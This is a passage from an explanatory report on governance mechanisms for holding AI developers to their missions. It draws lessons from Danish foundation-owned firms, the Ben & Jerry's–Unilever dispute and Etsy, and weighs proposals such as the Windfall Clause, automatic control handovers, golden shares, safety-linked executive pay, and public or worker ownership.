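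*Industrial foundations live forever* (Copenhagen Business School, 2015) reports that Danish industrial foundations live five times longer than other companies. But founders seldom give a failing company to a foundation, and this alone could produce a large gap. Suppose every company has a 5 percent chance of closing each year, whoever owns it, so the average company lasts 20 years. If founders hand over only companies that have already lasted 30 years, those companies will last 50 years on average, even if the foundations do nothing to help them. A fair comparison would measure survival in both groups from the age at which the foundation took over.

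Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the project behind their 2018 study. This funding doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to take the less flattering German study seriously.

### Why separate boards may help

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, uses data on 113 foundation-owned companies to examine why some foundations do better than others. It combines several features of each foundation's structure into a measure of "managerial distance", roughly how far the foundation's board stands from the running of the company. Companies with more distance performed better, and the link was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper, described in Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012), covered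 121 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008.

Their explanation is that the foundation's directors judge problems differently when they are more distant from the company. Suppose a director sits on the boards of both the foundation and the company, and votes for a new factory that then loses money. That director has to judge a plan they approved, and hears the excuses from colleagues they meet every month. Someone who sits only on the foundation's board sees a bad result, as an outside shareholder would, and asks who was responsible.

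The causation could also be reversed, since a company that does well may grow large enough to need two separate boards. Still, the finding is some evidence against having OpenAI's two boards overlap.

However, Hansmann and Thomsen measured economic performance, and they argue that distance improves it by putting directors in much the same position as profit-seeking owners. A more distant OpenAI Foundation might therefore become better at noticing poor management but also more impatient for profit. It would serve the mission only if its directors asked about safety as persistently as an owner asks about earnings.

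A foundation that holds the votes can act forcefully, as Novo Nordisk's did in 2025. That October, the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would step down because the foundation wanted a more thorough change of the board than they did. Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its competitor Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted it to respond faster. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, then became chair of the company too, which made the two boards less separate. So a controller that cannot pocket the profits may still replace a board, but here it did so to make the company more competitive.

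### What Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's were responsible for protecting its mission but owned none of the company. Unilever (2000) agreed to buy Ben & Jerry's in April 2000 for $326 million and made unusual promises to win the deal. The merger agreement, which co-founder Ben Cohen later filed in court with the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), created an 11-member board with seven independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever, as the only shareholder, had to elect the people they chose.

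The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, approving an advertisement or licensing the brand name if it reasonably found that the action would damage the brand's essential character. Unilever kept responsibility for finance and operations and had final authority over the annual business plan. It could also appoint and dismiss the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board.

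Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time as saying that Ben & Jerry's independent board would be permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The foundation, a charity funded by Ben & Jerry's, filed the brief jointly with the independent directors. By their account, the board used its authority for two decades, preventing the closure of a Vermont factory and resisting cheaper ingredients.

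The first major dispute began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. According to a court filing by Ben & Jerry's (2025), Unilever at first said it had always recognised the board's right to make decisions about the social mission. But in June 2022, Unilever sold the brand's rights in Israel and the occupied territory to a distributor that would continue the sales.

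The directors had not consented, and they sued. According to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*, the settlement that December ensured the ice cream would stay on sale across Israel and the West Bank. In return, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay human rights groups and Palestinian farmers.

### How the owner prevailed

The directors sued again in November 2024, and Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Much of the second column below is the directors' account, which Unilever and Magnum dispute.

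| Promise in 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The board has primary responsibility for the social mission | The directors say Unilever blocked several statements about Gaza from late 2023, and one in January 2025 because it named Donald Trump. Unilever denies censorship. |
| The board can stop the chief executive from licensing the brand name | Unilever itself sold the Israeli rights in 2022. |
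| Unilever consults the board before removing the chief executive | The directors say they had four days to respond in March 2025. Unilever says he resigned. |
| Unilever removes independent directors only if most of them request it in writing | In December 2025 Magnum adopted new eligibility rules that disqualified the chair and other directors. |
| The company makes yearly charitable contributions | The foundation lost its funding in April 2025. |

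The December 2025 rules limited directors' terms to nine years, and Magnum applied the limit to directors already serving. The directors call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Magnum also had complaints unrelated to politics. It accuses the former chair, Anuradha Mittal, of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She has sued both companies for defamation, saying they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

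Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026) reports that a Unilever-backed audit found weak financial controls at the foundation, which disputes the findings. The promise to fund the foundation also allowed Unilever to stop the money after the first ten years if it no longer found the foundation's work "reasonably acceptable".

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he did so because the merger agreement did not allow the independent directors or the foundation to sue on the company's behalf. Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, quotes him as accepting that the board's authority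 was "in tension with" the limits on its power to sue.

The agreement to sell Ben & Jerry's to Unilever lets directors enforce the rule against removing them, and lets two named individuals enforce promises about staff, but it names no outsider who can enforce the clauses on the social mission. The only parties to the agreement were Ben & Jerry's and two Unilever subsidiaries. Once the sale closed, Unilever owned the company that had the right to complain if Unilever broke those clauses. DeepMind's founders may well have had the same problem with their 2014 agreement with Google.

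The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over missed payments are going ahead, but Magnum did not wait for the result. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reported that within days of the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors to the independent board and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen says the company appointed them improperly, while a company spokesperson said the appointments give it the governance the merger agreement requires. The foundation will suspend its work at the end of 2026 unless a court intervenes.

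The dispute has not obviously hurt the business. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports that sales grew 9 percent in the first nine months of the year. Ben & Jerry's still runs social campaigns, including support for refugees in Britain, so its mission has not disappeared, but the owner seems to have much more say over what it includes.

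Jesse Fried has cited these directors as guardians whom an owner couldn't easily remove, and for 25 years that was true. But they held their seats only under a contract. Unilever owned all the shares, which let it change the bylaws, choose the chief executive and control the foundation's income. The directors would have been harder to remove if they had held stock that elects the board, as OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust do, and if the agreement had let them sue over the mission.

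### Etsy under pressure from investors

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had no independent guardian. In 2012 the nonprofit B Lab certified it as a B Corp, a label for companies that meet B Lab's social and environmental standards. The label is separate from the PBC legal form. Etsy went public in April 2015 at $16 a share, with one class of stock. By early 2017 the price was around $10.

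On 2 May 2017 the hedge fund black-and-white Capital, which owned about 2 percent of Etsy's stock, publicly asked the company to cut spending and consider selling itself. The same day, Etsy replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and announced 80 job cuts. It announced about 140 more in June, bringing the total to roughly a fifth of its staff.

To keep the B Corp label, Etsy would have had to become a PBC, which at the time required approval from the holders of two-thirds of its stock. In November 2017 the new chief executive, Josh Silverman, decided not to try, and Etsy gave up the label. Its share price had roughly doubled by the end of the year. Etsy still pursued some social aims, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from its shipping.

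A fund with 2 percent of the votes could not have forced any of this alone. Its demands threatened the directors because other shareholders might agree, and together they could replace the board or accept a takeover offer. This is close to the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales describe, although Etsy's spending may also have been wasteful. A similar fund would have much less power at Anthropic, where outside shareholders cannot elect a majority of the board.

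### How much of this applies to AI?

We cannot estimate from these cases how often mission control fails. Researchers study foundation-owned companies that have survived, and journalists write about Ben & Jerry's because its directors and owner fought. Both are less likely to cover a foundation whose company went bankrupt early or a mission board that quietly did its job.

The missions also differ. According to *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, an industrial foundation's most important goal is to preserve its company. Its purpose therefore seldom conflicts with the company's sales. When Carlsberg sells more beer, its foundation has more to spend on science. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that foundation-owned companies kept up their sustainability work during the 2008 financial crisis, when many others cut back. This suggests they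 will bear some cost for a social aim, but such programmes probably cost far less than withholding a main product would.

An AI developer's mission may require it to give up a year's revenue from its best model. The closest case here is Ben & Jerry's decision to stop selling in the West Bank, which Unilever reversed within about a year. The territory must have provided only a small part of Unilever's sales. If Unilever would not accept that loss, we should not expect an AI developer's investors to accept a much larger one merely because a contract requires it.

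AI developers also need far more capital. A company that earns 15 percent a year on its capital and reinvests all its earnings doubles in size about every five years, which may be fast enough for a brewer. Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold in one year, and the company had to pay for enough computing to support that growth.

Even Carlsberg's foundation loosened its rules when the company wanted to make a very large purchase. Its charter had required it to own a majority of the brewer's capital, but in 2007 it changed the charter to require only a majority of the votes. Carlsberg then sold new shares to help pay for the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. AI developers can also raise money by selling shares while their controlling bodies keep a majority of the votes, but investors may still attach conditions, as OpenAI's did.

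Distance between the boards is also riskier when a company changes quickly. A foundation director who reviews a brewer's results every quarter can usually correct a mistake in time. With an AI model, three months may be longer than the time between the first warning and the release. A separate board would need faster reports than a Danish foundation does, and its own people who could understand them.

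Danish foundations have had generations to work out what their directors should do. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, notes that foundation law and government supervision also affect how they operate. Anthropic's trust has had its board majority for less than a year. But experience alone may not be enough. The Ben & Jerry's board had two decades of it before 2021, and its directors still had little idea what Unilever would do once their decisions became expensive.

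## What other ways of keeping controllers to the mission have been proposed?

Unilever mostly kept its promises to Ben & Jerry's until they became expensive. Several proposals are meant to keep AI developers from doing the same. Some would fix a company's obligations before anyone knows what they will cost, while others would change how decision-makers are chosen, paid or given votes. Developers have tried few of these proposals, so most are supported more by reasoning than by results.

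### A promise to give away extreme profits

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to donate part of its profits if they become enormous. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) set out the terms in *The Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) expanded on them in a report of the same name, which OpenAI helped fund. The donations work like an income tax, with rates that depend on the company's profits as a share of the world's total economic output.

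| Annual profit as a share of world output | Portion of the profit in that band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the profit.

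The thresholds are very high. If world output were $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed $120 billion, and would owe only $10.8 billion on profits of $1.2 trillion.

OpenAI's profit cap left investors with nothing above their limit, but a company that signs the Windfall Clause keeps at least half of every extra dollar of profit, so its owners would still want it to grow. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a model of companies competing to build transformative AI to argue that the clause might make them slightly less eager to win. If winning is worth $100 billion and the winner must donate $20 billion, the winner finishes only $80 billion ahead of the losers, so cutting corners on safety to win is worth a fifth less. The clause's published donation bands would usually have a weaker effect than in this example.

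The promise is cheap if a company makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning such profits from 2060, and put the promise's expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. Discounting the payments at their rate of 10 percent a year gives a figure closer to $1 billion. The low cost also helps to make the promise legal, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what directors could expect when they made it. If a company waited until enormous profits looked likely, the promise would be much more expensive and its directors would find it harder to justify to shareholders.

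Once the promise applies, the developer also has a financial incentive to escape it. In comments from 2020, published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike wrote that a company earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to get out of it. That figure is too high, because the company would owe about $1.7 trillion under the published bands and the 2060 forecast, but it would still have reason to spend heavily on lawyers. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* adds that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks the contract.

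O'Keefe and colleagues reply that careful drafting and monitoring would close some loopholes, but they accept that the clause cannot solve the problem of a company deliberately defying it. Their design has an advantage over the Ben & Jerry's agreement in that somebody outside the company could sue, because the organisations that would distribute the money are parties to the contract.

Investors might also prefer companies that had not signed, as OpenAI found with its cap. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit managers, who would gain power at shareholders' expense and might race harder as a result. Independent distributors would limit that power if managers could not choose them.

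No major AI developer has signed a windfall clause. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020) gave a 1 percent chance that one would commit by 2025. Even if a developer signed and kept its word, the same people would still decide when to release its models.

### Handing over control automatically

A founder who promises to give up control when the time is right usually also decides when that is. An automatic handover removes this choice because the charter moves the founder's votes to a mission-led body on a fixed date, or when an outside body certifies that a specified event has happened. Anthropic's trust gained its board majority in roughly this way, on a schedule based on time and money raised.

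The founder must also be unable to change the schedule. The Trade Desk's founder kept his special votes past their expiry date because stockholders agreed to extend them. A developer could prevent this by requiring the future controller's consent to any change and by placing the votes with an independent agent who must transfer them when they are due.

A fixed date for handing over control is hard to dispute, but a founder can prepare for it. They could release a risky model a month before the handover, or sign computing contracts so large that the new controller cannot afford to delay anything.

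Events are easier to manipulate. Suppose the founder loses control when the developer's annual revenue reaches $100 billion. Customers spend $110 billion on its models, half of it through cloud companies that keep 30 percent of what they collect. If the developer counts everything customers pay, its revenue is $110 billion and the founder loses control. If it leaves out the cloud companies' share, its revenue is $93.5 billion and the founder keeps control.

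A test of what the models can do would be closer to the mission, but developers could withhold their best model from it, avoid training models in the skills it measures, or lobby for a narrow definition. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is the nearest real example, though it governed Microsoft's access to technology rather than control of OpenAI. As Willison shows, the two companies twice changed how they would decide whether OpenAI had built AGI, then dropped most of the consequences of that decision. Neither company had to cheat, because they could renegotiate whenever both preferred different terms, without anyone else's consent.

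An outside certifier helps only if the company cannot choose it, withhold information from it or stop it from starting. The future controller should therefore be able to request a ruling, and control should pass if the company withholds evidence. But the future controller may want power early, just as OpenAI's board had a financial reason to declare AGI early, so it should not make the ruling itself. With a final date for the transfer, control would pass even if the certifier never reached a decision.

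Control could still change hands during an emergency, or pass to people who are not ready for it. Letting the new controller postpone the handover for a few months would reduce these risks without giving the founder a way to delay it.

### Paying founders to let go

Someone could also pay the controller for what they would lose by giving up control. In the handover model, a founder with 20 percent of a $100 billion company loses $4 billion by giving up control and keeping the shares. If the founder values the benefit to the mission at $100 million, they need a payment of $3.9 billion to break even.

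The company could pay the founder in new non-voting shares. Since caution would reduce the company's value to $90 billion, the founder's holding would have to rise from 20 percent to about 24.3 percent. The value of the other shareholders' stock would fall from $80 billion to about $68 billion.

Those shareholders have little reason to agree. They might pay to remove a founder who was wasting money, because the company would then be worth more. Here, caution would cost them $8 billion, and they would pay the founder another $3.9 billion. They would gain only if the new controller prevented something worse, such as an accident that ruined the company. Otherwise, the money would have to come from a donor or a government.

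Payment is most likely to be enough for controllers who mainly want money, or for founders who are tired of the job. Outside investors may need no payment beyond keeping their shares, since few of them care about running the laboratory. Amazon and Google already hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, though neither gave up control to get it. But Google refused to give up control of DeepMind even when it could have kept full ownership. A founder who expects guardians to harm the mission may also refuse any plausible sum.

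Shares would also leave the former controller, whom staff might still listen to, with a reason to oppose costly delays. Fixed annual payments would weaken that reason, because a delay would not reduce the payments unless it threatened to bankrupt the company.

### Making guardians independent and attentive

Guardians' own circumstances affect how they use their control. A fixed salary pays them for their time without giving them a stake in the share price. This works only if managers cannot cut the salary, so it should come from a fund set aside in advance.

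The prospect of a later job can influence guardians more than their salaries do. Suppose a guardian earns $300,000 a year and hopes to advise one of the company's suppliers afterwards for $2 million a year. Three years of that work would pay as much as 20 years as a guardian. A five-year ban on working for the company, its suppliers or its main investors would remove the temptation. But it would also discourage AI experts from becoming guardians, because they have the most offers to give up, so the fund might have to pay them for part of the ban.

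Guardians also need their own experts. A team of 30 at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, about 0.02 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so money is not the obstacle. The OpenAI Foundation can already demand the resources it reasonably needs from OpenAI, but it seems not to have hired anyone to oversee the company. A charter could require guardians to keep such a team and give the team the right to see internal test results.

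Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so they depend on their colleagues for reappointment. A single term of six or seven years would let them vote without worrying about reappointment, but it would also keep a lazy trustee in office longer. An outside body could have the power to remove trustees for missing meetings or hiding conflicts of interest, but not for their decisions.

Guardians who choose their own successors may choose people like themselves. Scientific academies, universities or courts could fill the seats instead, but the company would have a reason to seek those institutions' favor, for example by funding their research. Dividing the appointments among several institutions would make gaining that favor more expensive.

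Drawing guardians by lot from a pool of qualified people would make them harder to influence in advance. If 15 people in a pool of 50 are close to the company, a random draw of five gives them a majority about 15 percent of the time. If 30 of the 50 are close to it, they get a majority 69 percent of the time. A lottery therefore protects against a company that picks guardians one at a time, but not if the company can fill the pool with people close to it.

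Secure and well-staffed guardians would be even harder to hold to account than the ones Fried and Reiter called "agents without principals". Publishing their reasons would let outsiders criticise them, and removing guardians for neglect would deal with the worst cases, but neither measure would reward good judgement.

### One share that outvotes the rest

A company could give a purpose trust a single share that overrides all the others on certain decisions, such as amending the charter, selling the company or releasing a model. The share would carry no claim on profits, and the trust could not sell it. Governments have used similar "golden shares" to block takeovers of companies they had privatised.

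Anthropic already has most of the parts of such a share, but different parties hold them. If the votes of the founders' Class F share passed to the trust instead of lapsing, the trust could elect the other three directors as well as its own four, and defeat any stockholder proposal that needed a simple majority.

An overriding share takes the final decision away from founders and investors without changing what they want. How useful it is depends on whether it carries a veto or the power to give orders. A veto can stop a release or a merger, but it cannot make a company hire more safety researchers or fix a model that is already on sale.

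Investors might pay less for stock in a company that a trust could overrule, though they bought shares in Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic knowing they could not control those companies. Putting so much power in one place may be the greater danger. Anyone who won over three of five trustees would control the whole company, and shareholders would not have enough votes to stop them. The charter could limit the trust's share to a short list of questions, and a court could have the power to transfer the share to a new trust if the trustees betrayed their purpose.

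### Tying executives' pay to safety

Boards can also change managers' incentives. A company could hold back part of an executive's pay for several years and cancel it if a model the executive approved caused serious harm.

The sum held back has to be large to affect a decision. Suppose an executive gets a $10 million bonus for launching a model this year, and the company holds back $30 million for seven years. If launching now raises the chance of a serious accident by 20 percentage points, the executive expects to lose $6 million and still comes out $4 million ahead. The company would have to hold back more than $50 million for the executive to do better by waiting.

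Bonuses tied to the mission could work for hired managers but are unlikely to work for founders. An Anthropic founder with $20 billion of stock gains $200 million whenever the price rises by 1 percent, and no ordinary bonus could match that.

Such pay could also encourage executives to hide accidents. If executives lose half of the held-back money for an accident they report and all of it for one they are caught hiding, an executive who cares only about pay will hide an accident whenever the chance of discovery is below 50 percent. Outside auditors could raise that chance, and the company could reduce the penalty for accidents that are reported promptly.

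Rare accidents are a harder problem. A company with a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding one for a decade. If careless management doubles the annual risk, the chance is still about 82 percent, so most careless executives would collect their money. Boards could instead reward things managers do often, such as quickly fixing problems that auditors find. Executives would then concentrate on whatever the board measured, but their actions would at least affect the results.

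### Public ownership

Public ownership would give the people affected by AI a claim on its profits, a say in its use, or both. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would require companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales to transfer half their stock to a federal fund. Seven commissioners would vote the shares, including one chosen for expertise in AI safety. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list provided by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party.

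The fund would receive half of every class of stock, so at Meta it would have half the votes, and Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 61 percent to about 30 percent. Half the votes are enough to block a proposal but not to pass one alone. This fits Sanders's stated aim of giving the public the ability to "say no" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). At Anthropic the result would be less clear, because a single Class F share cannot be halved. If the founders kept it, they would still win the general vote.

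The commissioners would also face financial pressure. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* proposes paying out 5 percent of the fund each year, about $350 billion, or more than $1,000 per person at first. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its stock and that Sanders expected the money to come from company dividends. Because the public would own only half of the shares, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in total dividends. By comparison, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Commissioners would therefore have a strong reason to want higher profits, and any who delayed a profitable model could be blamed for smaller cheques.

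*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that state ownership replaces market incentives with political ones. A regulator might go easy on a company whose falling value would cost the government money. A president might press a company to serve political ends and justify it as protecting the public's investment. Huddleston and DeHaven ask how the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would have gone if the government had also been a large shareholder. A company with many customers can refuse one of them, as Anthropic did, but refusing would be much harder if that customer also held half its votes.

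Supporters of public stakes have some answers. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* calls for strict separation between the government's roles as owner, customer and regulator, and for a rule that a public stake gives no immunity. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics overlook the civic benefits. Voters can also remove a president, but not Musk or Zuckerberg.

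But even honest commissioners would have different goals from the developers' missions. The bill would direct them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, mainly for Americans, while OpenAI promises to benefit all of humanity. The bill is also unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call, and Huddleston and DeHaven cite the argument that taking half a company's stock without compensation would violate the Constitution.

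OpenAI itself has suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5 percent of their stock, which would transfer much less power. The Next Web (2026) reports that Altman considers a public financial interest the best way to share AI's gains. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the talks were at a very early stage in July, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join.

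A 5 percent stake would not let the government outvote other shareholders, but Axios pointed out that it would give the government a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit a release. If a delay cut OpenAI's $852 billion value by 5 percent, the government would lose about $2.1 billion. That is a small sum for the US government, but it might matter more to politicians who had promised voters a share of the gains. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which also holds a nonvoting stake of about 5 percent in a developer, avoids this conflict of interest as long as no regulator controls the fund.

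### Worker ownership

Employees could jointly own a developer and elect its board. They often know about a danger before outsiders do, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that a board with their support is hard to defeat.

But an AI developer has few employees for its size, so each would have a lot to lose from caution. If 5,000 workers shared profits of $5 billion a year equally, each would receive $1 million, and a delay that cut profits by a tenth would cost each of them $100,000. They would have more reason to resist the delay than most outside shareholders would.

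A company could keep profit from swaying workers' votes by giving them votes but no share of the profits. Anthropic's employee stock carries limited votes and no economic rights, though many employees also own ordinary shares. Workers without any stock might judge a risk more fairly, but a developer that paid only salaries would struggle to hire people who could get rich working for its competitors.

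In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the pressure on AI developers comes from an economy that aims at endless growth. They propose treating AI as a commons, a resource that society manages together. If they are right, giving the shares to workers or the public will change little as long as every developer has to outgrow its competitors. Their remedy would also require changing much more than the developers.

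| Proposal | What it changes | Has an AI developer tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | How much of an extreme profit owners keep | No major developer had signed by 2025; OpenAI's profit cap was similar but stricter, and OpenAI dropped it |
| Automatic handover | Who decides when control passes | Partly: Anthropic's trust gained its board majority on a schedule |
| Payment for giving up control | What a handover costs the controller | No known case |
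| Guardians' pay, terms and selection | Guardians' independence and attention | Partly: Anthropic's trustees hold no company stock, but they choose their own successors |
| Overriding share | Who has the last word | Partly: Anthropic's trust elects most directors but cannot override every vote |
| Safety-linked pay | What hired managers gain from a risky launch | No known case that depends on long-term safety outcomes |
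| Public ownership | Who receives profits and, in Sanders's bill, who votes | OpenAI has proposed a 5% government stake |
| Worker ownership | Whether staff can choose or overrule directors | Partly: Anthropic's employees have limited votes |
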